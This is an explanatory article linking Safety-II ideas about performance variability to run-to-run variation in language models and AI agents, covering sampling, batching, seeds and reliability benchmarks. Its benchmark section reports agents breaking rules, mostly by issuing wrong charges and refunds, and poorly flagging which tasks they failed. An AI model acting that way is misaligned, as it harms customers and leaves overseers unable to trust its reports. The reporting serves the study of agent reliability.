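# Variability in AI outputs as a resource or a hazard for safety

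## What does Safety-II say about variability in human work?

Safety scientists use "performance variability" to mean differences in how the same work goes from one person, occasion or run to the next. Two nurses hand over a patient differently, and the same nurse does it differently on a quiet morning than on a crowded night. Similarly, an AI model may give two different answers to the same request. Followers of Safety-II, a school of safety science that takes its name and most of its ideas from Erik Hollnagel of the University of Southern Denmark, hold that people vary what they do to fit the situation, and that this is why work mostly goes well and also why it sometimes goes badly. An engineer's first instinct may be nearly the opposite, to see variability as a hazard and reduce it. Whether the Safety-II claim applies to AI depends on what the claim assumes about the worker.

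### Two definitions of safety

Most people think of safety as the absence of accidents. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on healthcare, calls this view Safety-I, which holds that a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. According to the paper, Safety-I assumes "bimodality", meaning that each part of a system, whether a pump or a person, either works or fails. On this view, accidents come from failures, so the safety manager traces the failure, removes its cause or adds a barrier against it, and meanwhile holds everybody to the procedure. People look like a liability because they are the most variable parts of the system.

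Safety-II considers a system safe when as many things as possible go right, rather than when as few as possible go wrong. It defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. An investigator using this approach studies how a job usually succeeds before asking how it failed on a particular occasion.

Safety-II appeals partly because successes far outnumber accidents. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, the air traffic control paper that inspired the healthcare one, reports 37.5 million flights and 75 accidents in 2012, or one accident for every 500,000 flights. Safety staff mostly study the accidents, so they know a good deal about how flights go wrong but rather little about how pilots and controllers make the others go right. Cooper (2020) objects in *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of Safety-II, that a high success rate can hide a great deal of harm. About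 125 million people worked in the United States in 2019, and 5,333 of them died of injuries at work. A success rate of 99.9% would have allowed for 125,000 deaths. This is a fair objection to anyone who would stop studying accidents, but Hollnagel and colleagues don't propose that. They tell managers to stay alert to failure, and they call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who co-wrote an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel in 2006, raises a deeper objection. In *Safety-III*, she argues that Safety-I never existed as he describes it. Hospitals sterilise instruments before anyone catches an infection. Engineers look for hazards, meaning states of a system that can lead to a loss, before anything has gone wrong. They also keep people in automated systems because people can change what they do when something unexpected happens. This account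 of standard practice differs from both positions in the white paper. Leveson would also drop the phrase "going right" as too vague, because a chemical plant can meet its daily quota and pollute its surroundings on the same day.

| | Safety-I | Safety-II | Standard safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety means | as few things as possible go wrong | as many things as possible go right | freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable |
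| People are | mainly a hazard | a resource for flexibility | there to prevent hazards and respond to them flexibly |
| Variability is | harmful, to be kept down | inevitable and useful, to be monitored and managed | a safety concern only when behaviour leaves safe boundaries |
| Investigators look for | failures and their causes | how work usually succeeds, as a basis for explaining the failure | the chain of events and its root cause |

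Safety-I seems to be only partly a straw man. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) contrasts centralised control, where the organisation decides in advance what is safe and aligns everyone with it, with guided adaptability, where it helps people adapt safely to what they meet. The paper cites a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries. In every country more than 60% of them, and usually more than 80%, checked compliance with procedures, wrote procedures and audited how people behaved at work. The focus on compliance attributed to Safety-I is therefore real, but the same people also assessed risks in advance, so their work is not merely reactive. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) also takes a middle position. It accepts that older safety science is too varied to fit under one label, but still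 finds two distinct ways of managing safety that can exist side by side. Leveson seems to be right about the history, but that doesn't settle whether variability has the role in safety that Hollnagel gives it.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Work as imagined is how designers, managers and regulators believe a job is done or should be done, while work as done is how people actually do it. Under Safety-I, the two should match, and any gap between them is a deviation to correct.

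Hollnagel and colleagues think the gap is unavoidable and give two examples from health care. A clinical guideline on a common complaint such as headache or asthma can run to fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time to treat anybody. Some publicly funded health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force, and staff who consulted them continuously would bring the system to a halt.

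People also do useful things that no procedure requires. Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced hospital secretary who kept a personal checklist for managing patients' blood-thinning drugs around surgery, though this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary could phone the physician and ask whether this was intentional.

Cooper objects that none of this is new, since specialists in job and task analysis have worked with the difference between planned and actual work since the mid-1960s. That looks correct. Verhagen and colleagues answer that some older theories did include such an understanding of the wider system, but that it received too little attention in practice. For the question of variability, why planned and actual work differ matters more than who noticed the difference first.

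### Why success and failure share a source

Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, starts from the claim that nobody can fully specify most modern work. To write complete instructions for a system, people would have to know how it functions, describe it without too much detail, and finish the description fairly quickly. The system would also have to stay the same while they did so, which he thinks is the most important condition. Hospitals and air traffic control keep changing, so their instructions will always leave things out, and workers will always meet conditions that differ from those the instructions were written for.

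Workers have to adapt when conditions differ from those their instructions were written for. In the emergency department that Verhagen and colleagues describe, the work instructions are based on the department having enough capacity for its patients, but the number of ambulances and the supply of hospital beds and diagnostic tests vary. Clinicians respond by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, deciding who can wait, and borrowing space in an assessment unit.

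Because time and information are limited, the adjustments are approximate. A doctor may have only two minutes and half a medical history when deciding that a patient can wait. Usually the decision is good enough and the department gets through the night, but occasionally the waiting patient deteriorates. The doctor made the same kind of judgement for the same kind of reason in both cases. A rule forbidding such judgements would have protected that one patient, but it would also have jammed the department on all the nights when the judgement was sound.

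In this sense, success and failure both come from variability. Hollnagel concludes that managers cannot make work safe by suppressing it. In his view, they should watch for situations in which ordinary variations combine into something harmful, dampen the variation there, and amplify it where it leads to good results. He later developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to model such combinations.

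Leveson rejects the conclusion as an overgeneralisation, because a constraint can prevent some good outcomes and still be worth having. Her counterexample is the cockpit door, which airlines lock to keep out attackers. On a Germanwings flight, the co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Airlines still keep the locks because intruders are the more likely danger, and crews now have override codes.

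She is right about this, and her opponents partly agree. Hollnagel and colleagues say that well-engineered and predictable work, such as manufacturing, needs only small adjustments. Verhagen and colleagues add that checklists and strict routines suit high-volume clinics where circumstances change little. A weaker claim still seems hard to dispute, which is that constraining variability has drawbacks, and that these are greater where people can specify less of the work in advance.

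### A nurse and a missing dose

Leveson also attacks the idea that success and failure share a source. She finds no clear meaning in the Safety-II statement that "things basically happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome". Braking in time to avoid a collision and failing to brake in time are different events. An investigator already knows why drivers normally brake and needs to find out why a particular driver did not.

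Yet a real case of Leveson's illustrates the idea. A nurse preparing patients for surgery did not give them a certain medication. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. Then the hospital introduced a surgical procedure that required the drug, and nobody told her. The standard handover between physician and nurse had never included a question about the drug because none had been needed. The electronic health record did not specify who was responsible for giving it. The physician was confused about this too, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The patient suffered as a result. Nobody investigated with Leveson's methods until after the third such occurrence.

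The nurse's practice was correct under the old procedures, but the same practice did harm under the new ones, even though she was just as competent and had the same information. An investigator who looked only for the error would have stopped at her failure to give a drug. One who first asked how the work normally went would have learnt that she never gave it, and would then have asked what had changed.

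But the case is also awkward for Safety-II. The nurse's behaviour did not vary when the surgery changed, and the harm happened because nobody adjusted. After a long run of good outcomes, the whole team had come to believe that leaving out the drug was safe. This is Leveson's main worry about learning from success. People drift towards the edge of safe behaviour as they look for efficiency, and they usually discover where the edge is by crossing it. Hospitals had used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. Investigators can see what people do by watching everyday work, but they need a separate analysis of hazards to tell which habits are safe only while conditions stay the same.

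### What the argument assumes about workers and machines

Hollnagel lists many different reasons why human performance varies. Muscles tire and attention fades. People get bored or look for an easier way to work. Colleagues have expectations about how much effort is proper. Demands, resources, heat and noise change from day to day.

Only some of this variability is useful. A nurse who changes the order of her round because one patient has got worse is adjusting to the situation. A nurse who skips a check at five in the morning because she is exhausted is also varying her work, though not in response to the patient's condition. The term "performance variability" covers both cases, but the argument that variability is useful applies only to the first. Telling them apart in general takes a formal test, but the secretary's phone call to the physician worked well enough as an everyday version.

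The Safety-II argument assumes that workers have a purpose, a view of the situation in front of them, and some knowledge of cause and effect. They need these to make the everyday adjustments that Hollnagel and colleagues describe, which maintain the conditions that work requires, make up for missing time, materials or information, and avoid conditions that people know to be harmful. They also need them for the contributions that Hollnagel credits to people, who learn to work around design flaws, fit what they do to actual demands, interpret procedures, and notice when something is going wrong.

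Leveson accepts that people can do all this, but only under conditions outside the worker's control. A system's designers have to give people the information they need to detect trouble, accurately and in time to act, and people must have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the operators were highly trained and tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, so they lost both their instruments and their means of control. The nurse in the medication case had a milder version of this problem, since she couldn't easily learn from the record that anything was missing.

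The worker's purpose also matters, because skilful adjustment makes work safer only if safety is one of the worker's goals. Cooper gives the example of deep-sea fishing, where the master of a vessel decides alone and keeps fishing as conditions get more dangerous. The rate of fatal incidents halves where formal safety structures exist. Cooper presents the lone skipper as resilience engineering in its pure form, which is unfair to Provan and colleagues, who hold that the organisation has to guide people on when to trade one goal against another. His example still shows why purpose matters, since the skipper presumably reads the sea well and adjusts to fit the situation, but does so for the sake of the catch.

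These texts cover machines more briefly, and they agree with one another. Hollnagel writes that a machine's performance is nearly constant until it fails and somebody replaces it. Hollnagel and colleagues add that technology can run on its own only in a completely specified environment without unexpected variation, and that people have to absorb any variation that remains. EUROCONTROL finds it ironic that humans end up adjusting their work to suit machines because designers give machines little or no variability. Even Leveson agrees about machines, since nobody wants car brakes that vary or a heart monitor that behaves randomly.

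The scheme therefore covers people, who vary usefully, and machines, which are constant unless they are broken. An AI model that gives two different answers to the same request without being faulty fits neither description. So far, its variability is not a sign that it has the purpose, view of the situation and knowledge of consequences that make a nurse's variability useful.

### Adaptive capacity and its limits

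Adaptive capacity is an organisation's ability to change how work gets done when events fall outside the plan, and it is limited. Verhagen and colleagues describe two ways in which it fails. In decompensation, a peak in demand uses up the room for adjustment, as when every patient who could wait is already waiting and the assessment unit is full. In working at cross-purposes, each group adapts in ways that make sense for its own work but make the whole system perform worse, as when emergency and hospital clinicians manage referrals and admissions against each other. Either can happen without any person or equipment failing.

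Resilience engineering is the discipline that studies how organisations build this capacity and keep it. A resilient system, in Hollnagel's definition, can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance and so go on working. He breaks this down into four abilities, which Verhagen and colleagues illustrate with a hospital in the COVID-19 pandemic:

- To respond is to fit a prepared response to actual conditions, because the emergency that arrives seldom matches the one in the plan. The hospital changes staff schedules and moves non-urgent services into the community.
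- To monitor is to watch the surroundings and one's own performance for what could soon become critical. The hospital counts its COVID-19 admissions and the staff who are off sick.
- To anticipate is to look further ahead, at what may happen in the medium and long term. The hospital forecasts what a rise in infections would do to its capacity.
- To learn is to draw on experience and change procedures or roles accordingly. The hospital goes back over earlier waves and works out what helped and why.

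A doctor who improvises at night supplies part of the first ability. The others need memory and planning over weeks or years, and someone with the authority to change how the organization runs. This is why Provan and colleagues resist the idea that guided adaptability means leaving workers to manage on their own.

Safety-II has proved hard to put into practice. Provan and colleagues admit that it has left safety professionals confused about when to enforce the plan and when to back the person who departs from it. Cooper says that Safety-II has almost no methods of its own, keeps changing its definitions, borrows Safety-I's tools for actual problems and has no peer-reviewed evidence for its propositions. Verhagen and colleagues are far more sympathetic but confirm much of this for healthcare. Hospitals that already struggle to investigate adverse events now have an endless number of ordinary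 events to examine too, while regulators still expect reports on the adverse ones. Counting adverse events would also be an odd way to judge Safety-II, since that is the Safety-I measure, and there is no settled alternative.

They suggest modest changes. Investigators could ask what was ordinary about an incident as well as what was unusual, and the conferences at which doctors review deaths and complications could also cover cases that went as expected. The hardest problem they report is how to control variability. A FRAM analysis describes variability in detail but offers little guidance on what to do about it, and the advice to "dampen" variation tends to lead back to the constraints that Safety-II set out to criticise. A manager must also know which variation is harmful and which is useful before dampening one and amplifying the other.

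## Why does the same request produce different AI outputs?

Variation in AI outputs has several sources, and knowing them makes it easier to tell useful variation from harmful variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain these sources in *The Token Not Taken* with the example of a customer who asks a support agent for a refund. The agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans, uses tools such as an order database, receives the results and acts again. Given the same message, the agent looks up the order on one run and passes the case to a human on another.

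### From a prompt to a token

A language model works with tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is fixed and usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model takes all the text so far, including the company's instructions and the customer's message, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The scores can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax:

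$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which the developer can often set. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token gets a larger share of the probability, while a high temperature narrows them and makes the other tokens more likely.

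The table uses three of the options in Hydari and Iqbal's worked example and treats each option as a single token. (They have a fourth, denying the request, so their percentages at temperature 1 are slightly lower.)

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 65% | 87% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 21% | 9% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 14% | 4% |

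The software chooses a token by sampling. It lays these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a random number in that range. At temperature 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.65 and escalation covers 0.65 to 0.86, so the agent escalates if the number is 0.70. At temperature 0.5, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.87, so the same number leads to a look-up instead. The software then adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next one. An early difference therefore changes the text that all the later scores depend on.

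The scores depend on the text that describes the situation. If the customer had written that the parcel arrived broken, the model would have computed different scores. But the random number has nothing to do with the customer, so two people who send the same message about the same kind of order can get different treatment, and no fact about either of them would explain the difference. The nurse, by contrast, changes her round because a patient has got worse.

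### Why answers differ at temperature zero

A developer who wants consistent outputs can set the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, which can't be done with zero, so most software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. With no random number involved, the same prompt should always give the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because of how computers add numbers.

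Computers store these scores, and the numbers that go into them, with a limited number of digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1000 and 4 first, it gets 1004 and rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which adding eight numbers with a true sum of zero in different orders produced 102 different totals.

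Graphics processors (GPUs) divide a sum among many cores, but according to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, the calculation behind a language model's scores typically has no step in which the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Its researchers also repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The company therefore rejects the usual explanation, which many engineers believed, that the order changes because GPUs add partial results as the cores finish.

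They blame batching instead. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, because this is faster. The low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the sums according to the size of the batch. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum across several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of addition. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The server would return exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user can see or control what other users send.

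To measure the effect, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so nearly all the variety came from later splits. When the researchers replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

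This is strong evidence for the cause, since removing it removed the whole effect. It is weaker evidence that the effect matters, because it covers a single prompt and counts any difference in wording as a new answer. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so neither version was wrong where the answers first diverged.

The fix also slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels, or 42 seconds after some improvement. The researchers had not put much effort into speed. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software frameworks for running models have begun to adopt such kernels.

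Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change a token only when the two leading scores are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared 32,640 token choices. Only 62 (0.19%) changed, all among the 4.3% of choices where the two leading scores were closest. When they ran the texts alone a second time, no choices changed.

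Even a rate of 0.19% can affect many answers, because a long answer contains many choices and one change can alter everything after it. On a set of school mathematics problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to separate its two leading scores more widely. This reduced the share of answers that differed at any point between the two batch sizes from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

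The effect is also easy to miss in testing. In tests of one model, none of the batch sizes tried disturbed the scores when the text was 512 tokens long. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 disturbed the scores in more than half of the steps. An engineer who tested only the longer text would conclude that the system was repeatable.

### From a token to an action

In a chatbot, a different token often changes only the phrasing. An agent's output is also an instruction to other software, so the same small difference can change what the agent does. In the refund case, two runs may produce identical text until a token in the tool's name differs. One run calls the look-up tool with order number A173, retrieves the order record, and can then check whether a refund is due. The other calls the escalation tool with the reason "refund dispute", and the customer waits for a human.

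In another example from Hydari and Iqbal, an agent writes a database query. One version selects customers whose status is "active", while another selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". A reader could easily overlook the difference, but it gives the agent a different list of customers to work from.

Two runs can also differ for reasons besides sampling and batching. An agent builds the model's input from the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions, the retrieved refund policy, the list of available tools and other pieces. If the company has changed its policy since yesterday, the model receives a different input even though the customer typed the same words. A program then reads the model's output and carries it out. It may reject a badly formed instruction, try again, or give up after a time limit, so the same output can lead to different actions. Tool results vary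 too. A look-up may show a parcel in transit at nine o'clock and delivered at noon. Together, these differences can lead to a refund in one run and a refusal in the other.

An agent may stop offering a refund because the parcel has arrived, or it may escalate the case only because the random number used in sampling was 0.70. A manager who sees only the two outcomes can't tell whether a fact about the case or chance caused the difference, and may blame the model for being erratic when the database had changed, or look for a reason where there was none. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise companies to record the whole run, including the text the model received, the action the program read from its output, and what each tool returned.

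### What a fixed seed controls

Computers usually get random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting value, the seed. If two copies of a model start with the same text and seed, and compute the same scores at every step, they draw the same tokens from start to finish. Sampling is therefore repeatable in principle, even at a high temperature.

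A seed controls only the draw, however. Hydari and Iqbal divide the variation into six layers and ask of each what would make it repeatable:

| Layer | What can differ | Does a fixed seed control it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | the token drawn | yes, if the model, text and settings are the same | |
| Model computation and serving | the scores, before any draw | no | control of batching, hardware and model version, which users of a hosted service usually lack |
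| State and context | the text that the model receives | no | saved copies of documents, memory and tool lists |
| Parsing and orchestration | how a program reads the output and handles errors | no | the same program version, rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | what the agent observes | no | recorded or simulated tool results |
| Business outcome | the refund, report or code change | no | tracing and measurement of whole runs |

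Some companies let users set a seed but promise only to try to make outputs repeatable, since they may change the servers that run the model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's service that used fixed seeds and thousands of completions. The outputs still diverged occasionally, mostly at a small number of token positions. This is roughly what one would expect if small numerical differences change the output only when candidate tokens are nearly tied, though outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's servers to confirm it.

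### Why developers sample at all

Greedy decoding would remove the random draw and leave only the occasional effect of batching, but developers originally avoided it because it produced terrible prose. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, continue the opening paragraphs of web documents. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% for human text.

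Sampling from the whole vocabulary got rid of the loops but produced nonsense. Each of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make a passage incoherent. For example, a story about stranded whales mentioned an animal called the "umidauda". As a compromise, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. With this method, loops appeared in 0.36% of passages, and it scored best on a measure that combined human judgements with variety.

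Holtzman and colleagues plausibly suggest that the most likely text is so poor because people avoid stating the obvious and choose words that are less predictable but tell the reader more. They also found that a model gives a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats, which makes a loop hard to leave. Both points apply mainly to open-ended writing. In translation or summarising, the source text limits what can come next, and repetition is less of a problem. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that goal-directed conversation, such as the refund case, may fall somewhere in between.

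In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued that the way developers trained models gave repetitive text too much probability. Instead of using randomness to fix this, they trained models to avoid repetition and then used beam search, which looks for highly probable text without any random draw. Human judges preferred the results to those of nucleus sampling.

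Looping became less severe as models and their training data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from a school mathematics competition, at six temperatures between 0 and 1. They counted an answer as looping if a run of 30 words or word-pieces appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more. At temperature zero, one small model looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose answers it was trained on looped in 4%. The small model also looped far more on hard problems than on easy ones (51% against 13%). Raising the temperature removed most of the looping.

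Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a kind of maze to find out why greedy decoding gets stuck. At a junction with five branches, only one leads to the goal. The example walks take the right branch 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that hasn't learned which branch is right spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Going back to the start is then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it and makes no progress. Sampling lets the model escape this loop but doesn't teach it which branch is right. In a version where the example walks sometimes tried wrong branches too, the trained model at temperature 1 needed 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal only about 72% of the time. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap" for this reason.

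Another version of the maze bears more directly on whether randomness is useful in itself. Here the example walks chose evenly among the branches and started again after a dead end. Under greedy decoding, the trained model kept returning to the same one or two branches and found the goal in 44% of cases, but with sampling it succeeded in about 99%. When the example walks were changed to favour untried branches, a model trained on them succeeded every time with greedy decoding. Randomness had been making up for the model's failure to take account of what it had already tried, and was no longer needed once training corrected that failure. These were small models in an artificial task, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to full-size reasoning models.

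Most developers keep the temperature well above zero. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that model providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so that models explore alternatives and avoid loops. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, especially on complex math and reasoning tasks.

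Some providers no longer let developers choose the temperature for certain models. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a developer sets. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite do the same, and that Google plans for later generations to reject requests that include the setting. Developers who use these models can't switch to greedy decoding for tasks where they would prefer it, such as deciding whether to look up an order.

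## How much do AI agents vary from run to run?

To find out how much its refund agent varies, a company has to give it the same request several times and compare the results. Few published tests do this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the share it solved in a single run. Two agents that solve the same share can behave quite differently.

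### Two agents with the same average

Suppose agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the other 40%. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Both average 60%, and a single run of the benchmark would not distinguish them.

Pass@k and pass^k distinguish agent A, which always solves the same 60% of tasks, from agent B, which has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. Testers calculate both for each task, then average across tasks. B's pass@5 is $1-0.4^5$, or 99%, and its pass^5 is $0.6^5$, or 8%. For A, both are 60%, because its result on a given task never changes.

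Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

$T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if it solves it exactly half the time. The formula equals twice the chance that two runs of the same task end the same way, minus one. Two runs of B both succeed 36% of the time and both fail 16% of the time, so they agree 52% of the time, slightly more often than two coin tosses would.

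| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Which agent is better depends on what happens to the output. If someone can pick out the good results, B is more useful, because five attempts nearly always include a success. If every attempt takes effect, A is easier to manage, because the company can find out which cases A gets wrong and give those to a human, while B may fail on any case. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice. This inconsistency could damage the airline's reputation and perhaps make it legally liable.

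Consistency is no sign of quality by itself, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

### Estimating consistency from five runs

Testers estimate an agent's true success rate on a task from a few runs, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. If B attempts each task five times, all five runs will end the same way by luck on about 9% of tasks, and each of those tasks scores 1. On about a third of tasks the runs will split four to one, which scores 0.36. The rest will split three to two, which scores 0.04. The average is about 0.23, nearly six times B's true consistency.

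With $K$ independent runs per task, the measured score exceeds the true value $C$ by $(1-C)/K$ on average. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would therefore average 0.2 instead of 0 with five runs per task, while A would still score 1.

On the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton dashboard where they publish their scores, Rabanser and colleagues explain that they want to describe the runs they observed rather than infer what more runs would show. Their preprint had used a formula meant for such inference, which gave every task with mixed results a consistency score of zero, whether the runs split four to one or three to two. The team corrected the mistake after four readers pointed it out, so the preprint's consistency scores are not comparable with the final ones.

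### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

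Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then changed the conditions in three ways:

- They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.
- They injected faults such as time-outs and server errors into tool calls, with a probability of 20% per call.
- They changed the format of data and tools without changing the content, for example by writing "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00".

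They also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after a task, and had a language model search the records for broken rules. The scores fall under four headings, and all run from 0 to 1. The ranges below cover the 15 agents on Princeton's leaderboard.

| Dimension | Measure | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome on each run | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| | same mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
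| | same order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| | similar use of time, money and other resources | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | accuracy kept when users rephrase the task | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| | accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| | accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Predictability | stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| | confidence is higher on solved tasks than on failed ones | 0.54 to 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
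| Safety | share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench makes consistent behaviour easier because it allows fewer kinds of action, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

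The paper calls outcome consistency low for all models. Scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, or roughly 0.44 to 0.84 after correcting for having only five runs. At the corrected values, two runs of the same task would end the same way about 72% of the time for the least consistent agent and 92% for the most consistent. Even the most consistent agent would therefore reach different outcomes in about one pair of runs in twelve, which seems like a lot for a company that handles thousands of refunds.

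The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. For example, a coding agent might read, edit and test files every time, but sometimes write the tests first. The resources they used varied too, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a hypothetical data analysis agent that makes three tool calls for one request and 47 for an identical one.

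The paper reports that agents cope well with technical faults but do worse when an instruction is rephrased, which it calls counterintuitive. The result for paraphrases looks sound and may understate the problem. The score compares average accuracy before and after rephrasing, so it would not drop if an agent solved the same number of tasks but different ones. The result for faults is weaker. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. If the experiments ran as written, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent, and high scores would be unsurprising.

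Newer models were better at judging their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which tasks they had failed, and some of the latest were worse. Such an agent may correctly rate its chances at 80% without being able to show its user which answers to check. Newer models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. A language model made these safety judgements, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this as a source of error.

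### What the variation can be blamed on

The team set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so that any remaining variation would come from sources other than sampling, such as rounding and batching. But users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their providers' default settings. According to the paper, six of the 15 models are in this category, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their variation probably comes partly from random sampling, so it can't be attributed to hardware and serving alone.

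This also complicates the paper's comparison of reasoning models with other models. The reasoning models were generally more reliable but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench, where they may have been at a disadvantage because the other models ran without random sampling.

The test doesn't separate variation that begins in the model from variation in the agent's surroundings. Web pages may change between runs on GAIA, and the simulated customer on τ-bench may word a reply differently. The scores may also be too favourable for the non-reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers may need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy, which would produce more variation than this test measured.

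### Why small models can look consistent

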